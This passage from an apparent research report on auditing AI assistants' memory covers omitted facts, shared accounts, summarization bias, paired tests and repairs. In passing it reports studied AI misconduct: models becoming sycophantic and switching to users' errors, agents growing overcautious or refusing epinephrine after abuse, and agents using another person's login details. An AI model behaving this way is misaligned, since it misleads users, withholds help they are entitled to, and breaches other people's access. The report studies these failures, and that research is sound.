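| "My sister Clara may be ill, so I might fly home." | User may travel for a family matter | At most, that she has a relative |
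| "Paulo, my manager, retires in June and wants the drawings before then." | User's manager Paulo needs drawings before June | His name and job, but not his retirement |

All three entries are true, and they may be enough to plan the architect's week. But they mention Clara only as the reason for a flight. If the architect later asks who in her family might need help this winter, Claude will have no information to answer with.

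Real entries can follow the same pattern. Dash and colleagues print one ChatGPT memory which records that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. It mentions the friends and relatives only as background to the user's feelings. One entry can't show what ChatGPT stored about them elsewhere. The Rutgers donation can't show how often relatives are left out, because software removed people's names before the analysis.

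A record can also keep the people but lose the relationship between them. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks, includes a case where the right way to return a purchase depends on how family members are related. The memory system retrieved the return procedure and the family members, but not the relationship between them, and the assistant followed an outdated example.

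Other designs record people better. *ContextFact* (2026) instructs its extraction model to attribute every action, feeling and belief to the person it belongs to. It also keeps an entry for each person and links it to everything substantive the conversation contains about them. Under those instructions, Paulo's retirement should be kept in memory even though it mainly concerns him. The model may not always follow the instructions, so an auditor would still have to check the entries.

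The auditor asks the user to list the people who matter to the tasks she uses the assistant for. For each person, the auditor looks for a name, a relationship to the user, and at least one relevant fact that would still be true if the user weren't involved, such as "Clara is a nurse" rather than "User is visiting Clara." If the record names most colleagues but lists relatives only as "user's mother" and "user's aunt," the auditor should check whether the user ever gave the relatives' names. A provider that consistently dropped the same kinds of people from millions of users' records would come closer to what archivists call symbolic annihilation.

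Clara can't correct her own entry because the memory page is in the architect's account, and she may not know that the page exists. If the entry uses "user's sister" instead of her name, a search for "Clara" won't find it. The architect can correct the entry, but she knows only her own version of events and may not notice that her version is incomplete. Bystanders picked up by a recording pendant have even less chance of getting an entry corrected, since the wearer may not know who they are.

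She may also have good reason to leave it that way. Some of the ChatGPT memories that Garimella examined identified other people, who had not necessarily agreed to it. Clara might prefer to be recorded only as "user's sister". The auditor should therefore count a detail about a third party as missing only if the user's tasks require it, and should not assume by default that a fuller description is better.

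### Several people using one account

When a couple shares an account, everything they type may enter a single record about "the user". If one partner says he eats no meat and the other later asks how to cook a steak, the software may treat this as a change of mind and overwrite the first fact. Jarin and colleagues warn that one person's information could also remain available to others who use the account, but they gave each test account a single invented user and did not measure this.

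*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on invented workplace conversations among many people. The best memory system answered 46.0 percent of questions correctly. A simple keyword search of the original messages scored 43.2 percent, ahead of four of the five memory systems. The researchers kept only questions that a basic search system had failed, so scores were low partly by design. They also suggest a plausible cause, which is that the memory systems use a person's identity to keep accounts separate but not to interpret what is said within an account, and tend to replace conflicting statements instead of recording that two people disagree.

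Memory software can also confuse people who share a name. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested this by putting ten LoCoMo conversations into one store and asking about speakers who shared a name with someone in another conversation. In 54 percent of cases, the text the software gave the model included a fact from someone else's conversation. The same confusion could arise in the many households where a father and son share a name, although few households would combine ten unrelated conversations.

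Voice recognition could solve part of the problem. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) describes a system that identified speakers with 95.0 percent accuracy on one collection of recordings and 87.9 percent on another. The researchers supplied the start and end of each utterance, which a device in a kitchen would have to detect on its own. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) reports that even systems designed for groups have trouble with nicknames and with remarks whose intended listener is unclear.

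It helps to name the person each memory entry describes. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), AI agents with a shared memory sometimes used another person's login details, mainly when the memory lacked the current user's own details and presented someone else's as hers. Naming the owner before or inside the entry prevented most of this misuse, but naming the wrong owner brought much of it back. Logins are easier to assign to a person than diets or illnesses, but an auditor can still look for entries that don't make clear whom they describe, such as "User is allergic to nuts" in an account shared by a household.

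A fact stored under the wrong person should have its own mark. It is in the record, so it isn't missing, but counting it as covered would hide an error that could hurt both the person it describes and the person it is stored under.

### Equal needs, unequal descriptions

Some of the best evidence that software can describe people differently comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, studied AI summaries of social workers' real case notes about older people in London. These summaries differ from an assistant's memories of its user, but in both cases a language model selects which parts of a longer text to keep.

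Rickman used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to make a second version of each note with the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same age, flat and illnesses. He removed notes that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and words apart from gendered ones. That left 617 pairs. Four models then summarized every version at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

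Because the two versions contained the same facts, any consistent difference had to come from the summarizing. With Google's Gemma, terms about health and appearance were more common in the summaries about men. With Llama 3 the counts were nearly equal:

| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
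| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms for men than for women, 8 percent more mental health terms and 10 percent more terms about appearance. Some pairs of summaries differed more than these percentages show. One man's summary listed hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "health complications". Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often to describe a medical history.

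Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for men. He searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities, so most of the difference came from what the models left out of the women's summaries. An auditor who checked only whether each statement was supported would have passed both versions.

Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024 and were small models even then, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The contrast between their results on the same notes is more useful, because it shows that summarizing doesn't have to produce the bias. It also means that a provider could introduce or remove such a bias, without telling users, by changing the model that writes memories.

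Research on medical scribes shows that omissions are common, but it is less informative about whose details are left out. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and found at least one verified error in 31.3 percent of the notes. Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits. The studies used different counting rules, and the products may also have differed. When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, 15.4 percent contained an omission, close to the 18 percent that doctors reported in another study.

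*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that errors in recognizing Black patients' speech could make their notes systematically worse. This is a reasonable prediction from Koenecke and colleagues' results, but it isn't based on measuring the notes themselves. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) says that earlier research had not settled whether AI scribes describe patients faithfully and neutrally.

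### A paired test

An auditor can adapt Rickman's method to an assistant's memory. The auditor writes a conversation containing 20 facts and makes a second version that differs in only one respect, such as a relative's name and pronouns, the user's dialect or the language. The auditor enters each version into a fresh memory, compares how many of the 20 facts each memory contains, and repeats the test many times with different conversations.

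The change must not alter the facts. For a test of languages, two bilingual readers should confirm that both versions contain the same information with the same degree of certainty. For a test of accents, several people with each accent should read the script, because a difference in results between two speakers may come from their microphones or how fast they talk. Testers should also choose names carefully, because a name can suggest age and class as well as gender or ethnicity.

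Some pairs should be exact copies, because memory software may store different facts from the same conversation on different days. Comparing these copies shows how much coverage varies when nothing about the person has changed.

The scoring rules must also stay fixed. When Fox and colleagues had an AI model recheck 1,295 possible errors, it confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. A change of that size halfway through a test would hide any difference between groups. The scorer should not know which version an entry came from, though this is hard when the versions are in different languages. The scorer should also check each entry against a written list of the 20 facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) concerns, as its title suggests, AI judges that check what a note contains but overlook what it leaves out.

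How many pairs the auditor needs depends on how much the results vary. If *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in coverage between the two versions, and *d* is the difference the auditor wants to detect, the number of pairs is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

The 1.96 is again for 95 percent confidence, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. For a difference of 10 percentage points, such as 60 percent coverage for one version and 50 percent for the other, some invented cases give these results:

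| Design | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 facts per conversation, each kept or lost independently | 16 points | 20 |
| 20 facts per conversation, often lost together (correlation of 0.2) | 34 points | 93 |
| One fact per conversation, with different results in 30% of pairs | 54 points | 228 |
| One fact per conversation, with different results in 50% of pairs | 70 points | 385 |

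Twenty pairs is too few for most products, because software that skips a conversation loses all the facts in it at once. About 100 pairs is safer until the exact copies show how much the results vary. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many.

Suppose the auditor runs 93 pairs and coverage is 10 points lower when the user writes in Portuguese. With a standard deviation of 34 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The auditor could say that the software keeps less from these Portuguese conversations, but not whether the difference is trivial or serious. If the auditor compares ten languages with English, and the comparisons are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if the software treats all the languages alike. The auditor should therefore adjust the results for the number of comparisons, as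 Rickman did.

Testing 93 pairs requires 186 fresh memories. Clearing one account between conversations is risky. When Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the memories from the five products they tested, all five still revealed some personal details. An outside auditor will usually have to run the full test on open memory software, where starting again is easy, and try a smaller version on the commercial product. The provider could run the full test on the product itself.

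If coverage is lower for one accent, the auditor should rerun the same scripts as typed text. If coverage is then equal for every speaker, the loss happened in speech recognition. Typed text doesn't show an accent, but it can show a dialect, so the auditor also needs to type the scripts in each speaker's own dialect, keeping its grammar and vocabulary. If coverage still falls, the step that writes memories is treating the dialect differently, which better microphones won't fix.

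## Testing how gaps change later answers

An auditor who has found a gap still needs to learn which answers it changes, and by how much.

Many researchers have tested how memory affects answers, but most of them add a profile, plant a misleading entry or leave an outdated one in place. Few remove a true fact and check how the answers change, so much of what follows about omission is inference.

### Five ways a gap can distort an answer

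An assistant with nothing stored may treat the user like anyone else. In a task from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, a user wants to acknowledge a Slack message from Darren, a close collaborator. The user's routine for privacy-sensitive messages, established months earlier, was to add one "eyes" reaction and send a short reply beginning "Consent check:". The assistant's notes had nothing about Darren or the routine. An archive still held the old conversations, but the assistant didn't open it. From its notes alone, it could do little better than write an ordinary polite reply.

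An assistant that remembers only a few facts about a user may give each one too much weight. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of a finance report. The assistant's memory contains the user's general preference for a model called Atlas, which is familiar and quick to configure. This preference misleads an assistant that treats it as the user's goal. A fuller record might include the user's views on accuracy or cost, which the assistant could weigh against the preference.

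A third distortion is treating an old state as current. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated months of conversation between an assistant with memory and users modelled on 22 real people, with a mental health crisis halfway through. In the anxiety simulations where the user never returned to the subject, 41.6 percent of the assistant's advice to users who were ready for longer-term steps still dealt with the immediate crisis. Every assistant in the study had memory, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the delay came from the remembered record.

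Software can also store a tentative statement as a certain one. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of Sharon Brown, an invented user who hopes to establish a sports academy and whose friends are generally supportive. Her stored memory describes her as actively building the academy with their support. An assistant that relied on this memory might advise her on hiring coaches before she has decided to go ahead.

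Finally, an assistant may tell the user that she never said something. Suppose the architect asks what she told Claude in May about Clara's tests, and Claude answers that she has never mentioned them. Claude has only failed to find a record, so the accurate reply is "I have no record of that." Updating memories can create such gaps. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that overwrote old entries answered only 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, mainly because it had erased the earlier values.

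### Asking the same question four ways

To find out whether a gap matters, the auditor asks the same question under four conditions, changing only what the model can read about the user:

1. Her full conversation history.
2. Her stored record.
3. The stored record with one category removed, such as health.
4. Nothing.

Comparing the second and third conditions shows the effect of losing the category. Comparing the first and second shows what the model loses by reading the record instead of the conversations. Comparing the third and fourth shows whether a partial record is better than none.

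The simplest method is to paste the text into new chats with memory switched off. This tests how the text affects the answer but not the product's own search, which needs a separate test. If the fact is already missing from the record, the auditor adds it instead of removing it. For example, adding "Clara may be ill, last mentioned in May" and asking for the holiday plan again shows whether that gap matters.

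The auditor must decide whether to remove indirect traces of a fact along with the fact itself. To copy a rule that excludes diagnoses, the auditor removes "has coeliac disease" but leaves "prefers rice to pasta". Measuring everything the record reveals about the user's health requires removing both.

The memory's length can affect answers too. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that even unrelated conversations changed how readily some models agreed with users. The auditor should therefore replace removed entries with neutral ones of similar length.

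The question also mustn't supply the missing fact or assume an outdated one. *STALE* (2026) reports that questions that assume old information easily mislead models, even though the models may recognize an outdated memory when asked about it directly.

If removing a fact doesn't change the assistant's answers, the result is hard to interpret, because the assistant may have been ignoring the fact all along. In one part of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), software retrieved text containing the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on the value in only 30 of them. The auditor should check that the assistant was using the fact in its answers before the removal.

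Besides marking answers right or wrong, it helps to record whether the assistant gave a suitable answer, gave an unsuitable one, asked for the missing information, or said it had no record. A low rate of one kind of error can be misleading. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the version without memory seldom gave an outdated answer, but it also rarely gave a plausible answer of any kind.

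### A worked example

Suppose the architect's record now includes her coeliac disease and her medicines. The auditor writes 20 questions whose answers should depend on her health, such as where to eat in São Paulo, and 20 that shouldn't. The model answers each question five times under each condition, which makes 800 answers. A marker who doesn't know the condition judges whether each answer suits her. These are invented results:

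| What the model reads | Suitable answers, health questions | Suitable answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 90% | 88% |
| Stored record | 70% | 86% |
| Record without health entries | 40% | 85% |
| Nothing | 45% | 60% |

Removing the health entries lowers the model's score by 30 points on health questions and by one point on the others. A similar drop on both would suggest that something else about the edited record was responsible. On health questions, the model also scores 20 points lower with the stored record than with the full history, so the record may lack health facts that the conversations contain, or hold them in a form the model uses less well.

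Some of each difference is chance, because a model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of a suitable answer under two conditions and *k* is the number of repeats, chance alone gives the difference for one question a standard deviation of:

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *k*]

With chances of 0.7 and 0.4 and five repeats, the standard error of the difference on a single question is 30 points. Averaging over 20 questions reduces it to 6.7 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 30-point loss runs from 16 to 44. If the auditor had asked each question only once, the interval would run from −1 to 61. That range includes zero, so the same loss could have been due to chance.

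Real questions differ in difficulty and in how much they depend on health, so the auditor should calculate the difference for each of the 20 questions and use the standard deviation of those 20 differences. It includes both chance and real variation between questions. More repeats can't make up for too few questions, because asking about restaurants 100 times would reveal little about how the assistant answers questions about medicines.

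The table shows 40 percent for a record without health entries and 45 percent for no record. The auditor shouldn't report this as evidence that the incomplete record is worse, because the same calculation gives an interval of −10 to 20 points for the difference. Detecting a real five-point difference would take about 300 questions with five repeats each.

Running the unchanged record twice shows how much the scores vary on their own, as the exact copies do in a paired test. Liu and Zhao ran every scoring job twice and recorded the difference.

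### How close researchers have come to this test

Liu and Zhao ran the closest published experiment. They gave three models each question with a correct memory, a distorted memory or no memory, and kept everything else the same. Removing the correct memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points on questions the models could answer only with that memory. Distorting the memory raised it by 84 to 93 points on questions that the distortion affected.

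This is direct evidence that a gap can change answers, but the effect was this large because the test was designed so that no other text contained the answer. The effect would probably be smaller for everyday requests with many acceptable answers.

*MemoProAgent* (2026) used three of the four conditions and added a version with search. The models had to decide when to offer help. Without any history, no model handled more than 0.6 percent of cases perfectly. The best score was 4.4 percent with a summary of the history and 6.1 percent with the full history. The task depended on memory, but even the full history was far from enough. An assistant that does badly with its stored record may therefore do almost as badly with a complete one, so the test needs to include the full history for comparison.

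### Memory and agreement with the user

Several experiments have tested whether memory makes assistants more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that this person was at fault in any way.

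Giving the model a short profile drawn from the student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either, and Llama 4 Scout's changed more with the conversations than with the profile.

The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, so the difference may not be due to what they left out. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information about the user, but the experiment can't separate the two.

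Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came closer to isolating an omission. They wrote conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals, and the assistant usually has a chance to respond. They then asked a related question with no context, with the full conversation, or with whatever a commercial memory system had stored from it. For GPT-5.2 on the moral questions, the results were:

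| What the model read | Correct answers | Correct answers that switched to the user's error |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 55.7% | 41.2% |

Bensal and colleagues think the memories kept the user's belief and lost the context that corrected it. Mem0 returned an average of only 1.3 short memories per moral conversation. In another test across models, the switching rate with Zep fell from 24.8 percent with a supportive assistant to 15.7 percent with a critical one. With Mem0 it barely changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 percent, which suggests its entries kept little of what the assistant had said. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent, so a correction did help when it came from the user.

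Omission explains only part of the effect. When the researchers varied the stored text and the surrounding instructions separately, both increased sycophancy, though the text had the larger effect. They had also designed every conversation to contain a tempting error. On science questions, GPT-5.2's switching rate stayed below 4 percent with all three memory systems.

An auditor should therefore look for one-sided entries. If Claude has stored that the architect believes a medicine is safe with her diet, the auditor should check whether it also stored the warning it gave her. Without the warning, the entry is a poor basis for advice, even though it records her opinion accurately.

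### Profiles, emotions and unwanted recall

*The Personalization Trap* (Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding user profiles changed how models interpreted emotions, in ways that reflected demographic biases. Although the experiment didn't remove any information, its result is a reason to worry about records like the donated ChatGPT memories, where age, gender and occupation were common among the health entries and symptoms were scarce. An assistant that knows a user's age and job but not what is troubling her may interpret her mood through the demographic facts, though nobody has tested that combination.

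Other researchers have studied over-personalization, in which an assistant brings up stored facts that don't belong in the answer. In *OP-Bench* (2026), every memory system did worse than the same model without memory, by 26 to 61 percent. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with a simple search of past text and 40.5 with a more elaborate system called MemU. The benchmark tests for intrusive use of memory, so a model without memory has an advantage.

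*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 conversations designed to make a model apply an earlier lesson where it doesn't belong. In one, a user verbally abuses the assistant for recommending epinephrine, which is dangerous for a child with a rare condition. Later the user asks about a different, otherwise healthy child in anaphylactic shock, and the model refuses to recommend epinephrine. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85 percent on average with no memory, 61 percent with the full history, and between 55 and 71 percent with four memory systems.

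Scores were also low with the full history, so missing facts can't be the main cause. Memory wasn't harmful in itself either. On the questions that followed harsh criticism, removing the abuse but keeping the medical facts raised the full-history score from 69 to 84 percent, close to the 87 percent without memory.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, a well-known complaint about unwanted recall, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. ChatGPT said it had added the sign partly because he had mentioned being there. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because the model already had his location from earlier chats. In both cases, the answer changed because ChatGPT's memory contained a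 true fact that he hadn't asked it to use, not because anything was missing.

### When no record beats a partial one

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents perform when stored facts stop being true. A simulated agent had to choose the right tool for a series of tasks, and the right choices reversed partway through. With append-only memory, which adds new entries without retiring old ones, the agent did well until the reversal. After the reversal, it succeeded on 21 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for an agent with no memory. An agent using the paper's own system, which retires contradicted entries, reached 95 percent.

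These were rules about tools, and a fixed program made the choices instead of a language model. A second test used user preferences, which are closer to what an assistant records, and showed a larger difference. After the preferences reversed, the agent with append-only memory succeeded 14 percent of the time, and the agent without memory succeeded 84 percent of the time. The agent without memory did so well because recent feedback determined the right answer and there was no old profile to interfere.

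Both results concern memory entries that should have been removed, so they are weak evidence about facts that were never saved. They are relevant to omissions when the missing item is an update, such as news of Clara's recovery that never reached Claude.

Append-only memory is also used in products outside the laboratory. *StaleBench* (2026) compared how two versions of Mem0 handled a fact that changed. The older version replaced the outdated entry, while the newer version kept both entries and ranked the outdated one first.

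Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which memory does more harm than good. Suppose an outdated entry reaches the model on a share *e* of questions, the model follows it on a share *f* of those, and the rest of the record raises the share of correct answers by *b*. Memory is then worse than none if:

*e* × *f* > *b*

If an old entry is retrieved for 60 percent of questions and the model follows it half the time, it spoils 30 percent of answers. A record that otherwise improves answers by 20 percentage points would then be worse than having no record for those questions, though it could still be well worth having for others.

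The experiments suggest that having no record can be better than having a partial one in three situations: when the facts have changed and the update is missing, when the record contains only one side of an argument, or when the question doesn't call for personal facts. When the answer depends on something in the record, even a thin record usually helps. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, when the user had been right and the model wrong, stored memories led the model to the correct moral answer 72 to 87 percent of the time.

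### Would a forgetful assistant ask?

There is some evidence that gaps make an assistant safer, perhaps because it has to ask about what it doesn't know, but also that they can make it overcautious. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested whether agents understood what a user had agreed to. With one underlying model, an agent called OpenJarvis applied agreements too broadly in 23 percent of cases with memory and 10 percent without, but it was overcautious in 48 percent of cases with memory and 67 percent without. With DeepSeek as the underlying model, it was overcautious 95 percent of the time either way.

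Liu and Zhao's experiment also partly supports the objection. Before using a model, they checked that it would usually report when a record was missing. Many of the failures after they removed a memory were therefore probably reports that it was missing. The failures with a distorted memory were more dangerous, because the memory gave the model a plausible wrong answer.

However, the objection applies to an assistant that can detect that it has no information, and a partial record can hide what is missing. An assistant with no record of the architect's diet might ask about it before planning a week of meals, but one that has stored "prefers rice to pasta" has less reason to ask because it already has a partial answer.

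Research on outdated memories suggests that assistants seldom notice when they should check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models with a limited budget for checking often relied on an inherited memory instead of checking its source. In *MEME*, six memory systems recognized, on average, only 1.4 percent of the cases in which a once-valid answer had become uncertain. A memory of Clara's tests is also uncertain after six months, so the right response is to ask how she is.

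The auditor can test the objection by counting how often the assistant asks a relevant question before it answers. If it asks about diet less often with the health entries removed than with no memory, the partial record is making the assistant skip a question that would have protected the user. If it asks equally rarely in both conditions, having no memory doesn't protect the user either.

### How one gap could lead to another

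A gap may also affect what enters the record later. An assistant that never asks about Clara may hear less about her and so have less to store. Meanwhile, the entries about the architect's work lead Claude to ask about work, and the architect says more about it.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) measured parts of this loop inside the memory. An agent repeatedly read some entries from its memory, answered a question and added its answer as a new entry. The memory could become 99 percent false without any attacker, because the agent unknowingly based new errors on old ones. The memory was append-only, so the agent could not overwrite earlier mistakes.

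Rewriting can also make a memory worse. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and checked whether each still correctly showed an event as planned, uncertain or complete. With Gemma, the share of memories that got this wrong rose from 16 percent at first to 78 percent by the fourth round. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for all of the rise. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang reports that GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote correct solutions to a set of puzzles into general lessons, then failed 54 percent of the puzzles it had previously solved with no memory.

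These experiments show that existing entries can corrupt later ones, but not that an omission grows. It plausibly could, since software compares new remarks with what it has already stored, but this remains a conjecture. The claim that users stop raising what the assistant never mentions is also a conjecture, because all these experiments used scripted or simulated inputs.

An auditor could look for the effect in an export by counting how often the architect mentioned Clara each month. A decline wouldn't prove much, because Clara may have recovered. In a stronger test, a researcher would ask volunteers to name two subjects that matter to them and are missing from their assistant's memory. The researcher would choose one at random, add an entry about it, and count how often each volunteer raised both subjects over the next two months. The assistant's questions would prompt some of those mentions,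 so the researcher should count replies separately from unprompted remarks. If unprompted remarks about the added subject became more common than remarks about the other one, the assistant's silence about it had probably led volunteers to mention it less.

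## Choosing a repair, and leaving some things unrecorded

If adding a missing fact improves an assistant's answers, somebody still has to decide whether to record it and, if so, how. The repair has to match the cause of the gap. A new note about Clara won't help if the software fails to retrieve the one already in the record, nor will better summaries if the architect never mentioned her.

| Cause of the gap | Repair | Money | Privacy | The user's attention |
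|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | Keep the transcript as well | Storage, and more text to read per answer | Her exact words remain on file | None |
| Summarizing | Link each entry to its source | Little | The source has to stay on file | A click when an entry looks wrong |
| Summarizing | Read the conversation again for missed items | Extra model calls for each session | More facts on file | None |
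| An exclusion rule | Tell her when something isn't stored | Almost nothing | Someone nearby may see the notice | An interruption each time |
| The fact never reached the assistant | Let her add a note | Nothing | A new fact on file, perhaps about somebody else | She has to write it and keep it current |

### What each repair achieves

Systems usually answer more questions correctly from transcripts than from extracted facts. In a preliminary test by Yang and colleagues, a system answered 74.1 percent of questions correctly from raw conversations and 50.7 percent from facts extracted in a single pass. The raw text was 12 times as long, at 157,000 tokens. Storing that much text costs little, but having a model read it is expensive, as An's cost figures showed.

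The larger risk is to privacy. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how easily someone with access to an assistant could get it to reveal a secret. They hid random codes in 500 chat histories and asked for them in several ways. With Gemma as the model, the assistant revealed 73 percent of the codes when its memory held raw messages and 29 percent when it held key facts. Switching from raw messages to key facts reduced correct answers to ordinary questions by only about five points.

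That result may make summarizing look better than it is. A summarizer can easily drop a random code as unimportant, but it might well keep a diagnosis. The loss in correct answers may also look small because the researchers accepted any answer close enough in meaning to the right one.

A second reading can find missed items without the software having to keep everything. The completeness check in ProMem raised coverage by 12 points, to 81.4 percent. The whole ProMem process, which includes other checks, took an average of 4.26 model calls and 21 seconds per session. It runs when the software writes the memory, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. Coverage depends on the model, and was only 43.1 percent when the small Llama 3.1 8B did the extraction.

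ProMem is also poor at keeping what the assistant said. On LongMemEval-S, it answered 72.1 percent of all questions correctly, against 65.1 percent for a simple search of the original text. But on questions about the assistant's earlier statements, it scored 42.7 percent and the simple search scored 98.2. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, found a similar gap with a different memory design, 60.7 against 91.1 percent. So a second reading is a good repair for missing facts about the architect, but if she wants to know why Claude steered her towards a particular clinic in May, she needs the transcript.

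Links to sources mostly help with distorted entries. If an entry reads "sister is ill", the architect can open the original chat and see that she wrote that her sister "may be" ill. Claude links to past chats when its answers draw on them, and ChatGPT users can open the chat, file or email behind a personalized answer from a list of sources. Because a missing entry has no link to follow, an auditor looking for omissions would need a list of conversations that no entry links to, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's help page describes one.

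Notices are the obvious repair for exclusion rules. Claude already gives some, but only one covers the sensitive topics it leaves out by default. More notices would reveal more gaps, though people tend to dismiss messages they see often. A monthly count that the user opens when she likes would interrupt her less. But a count such as "two remarks about immigration not saved" would itself record that she has an immigration matter, so the software should delete it once she has read it. Anthropic gives no figures on how many people act on its notices.

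If the assistant never received some context, the user can supply it in a note. The note should have a date and say what remains unknown, as in "Clara had medical tests in May 2026. Result unknown in December. Ask before planning." The closest evidence that this works is Liu and Zhao's experiment, in which models needed a correct memory to answer questions designed to depend on it. No one has yet measured how much a user's own notes improve everyday answers.

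### A statement of the record's limits

Some gaps will remain whatever the user or provider does, but an assistant could at least have a description of them. Archivists write such descriptions for their collections in guides called finding aids, which list who created the papers, which dates they cover and which parts are closed to researchers. The international standard for archival description, ISAD(G), also has a field for what archivists destroyed and why.

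A statement for the architect might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates covered | Chats since 10 July 2026. Entries from the older memory system may be incomplete. |
| Sources | Ordinary chats and Cowork tasks in the cloud |
| Sources excluded | Incognito chats, Cowork sessions on her laptop, chats using linked bank accounts, and anything outside Claude |
| Never saved for any user | Government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers, immigration status |
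| Sensitive topics | Saved only since 12 November 2026 |
| Known gaps | Most family events. In a November check, memory held 10 of 40 events from her diary. |
| Before answering | Ask about diet, health or limits on travel if the answer depends on them. |

The provider could fill in most of the table from her settings and its own rules, but only the user or an auditor can supply the known gaps. The table is also worded to protect privacy. It lists immigration status among the things Claude doesn't save for any user, which reveals nothing about her, and it mentions family events without naming Clara.

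She could paste the statement into Claude's memory today, although a filter might treat the words "immigration status" as the information itself and block them. No one has tested whether the statement would improve answers. An auditor who asks the same question under four conditions could add the statement as a fifth, then count how often Claude asks about her diet before recommending bakeries. The auditor should also count how often Claude asks about her diet when she only wants help with a spreadsheet.

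European law already requires companies to write part of such a statement. Under Article 30 of the GDPR (EUR-Lex, 2016), a company must keep a written record of the categories of personal data it processes and, where possible, when it plans to erase them. But the company has to show this record only to regulators and doesn't have to show it to users, and the record doesn't cover what the company leaves out.

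### The case for leaving gaps alone

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who studies internet regulation at Oxford, argued in *Delete* (2009) that people need forgetting. For most of history they forgot by default, and remembering took effort. Cheap storage and search made remembering the default. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist whom US border guards turned away in 2006. A guard had searched for his name and found an article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. The article was accurate, but the guard, a stranger, was judging him by something he had done four decades earlier.

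Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people set an expiry date whenever they store information. This would suit the note about Clara's tests, which could expire after six months unless the architect renewed it. A permanent fact such as an allergy shouldn't expire, so giving every entry the same expiry period would be a mistake.

There is some evidence that deleting old material from a memory does little harm to an assistant's answers. Rusu and colleagues removed 9.8 percent of the items in a large memory, choosing those that were old, seldom used and had few links to others. Correct answers fell from 30.0 to 28.4 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. However, the system did badly even before the deletion, and the same rule would delete a single mention of a user's sister in May long before a project mentioned every day.

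The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers another objection to filling gaps. Under her theory of contextual integrity, information should follow the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether it does depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is sent. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist but not to her employer.

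By this standard, a more complete record can be a worse one. Clara told her sister about the tests on the phone, probably in confidence. The architect then told Claude to explain a flight change. Clara didn't agree to Claude being told about the tests or storing the remark, and if Claude later mentions it in an email to a travel agent, it will also reach someone she never expected to have it.

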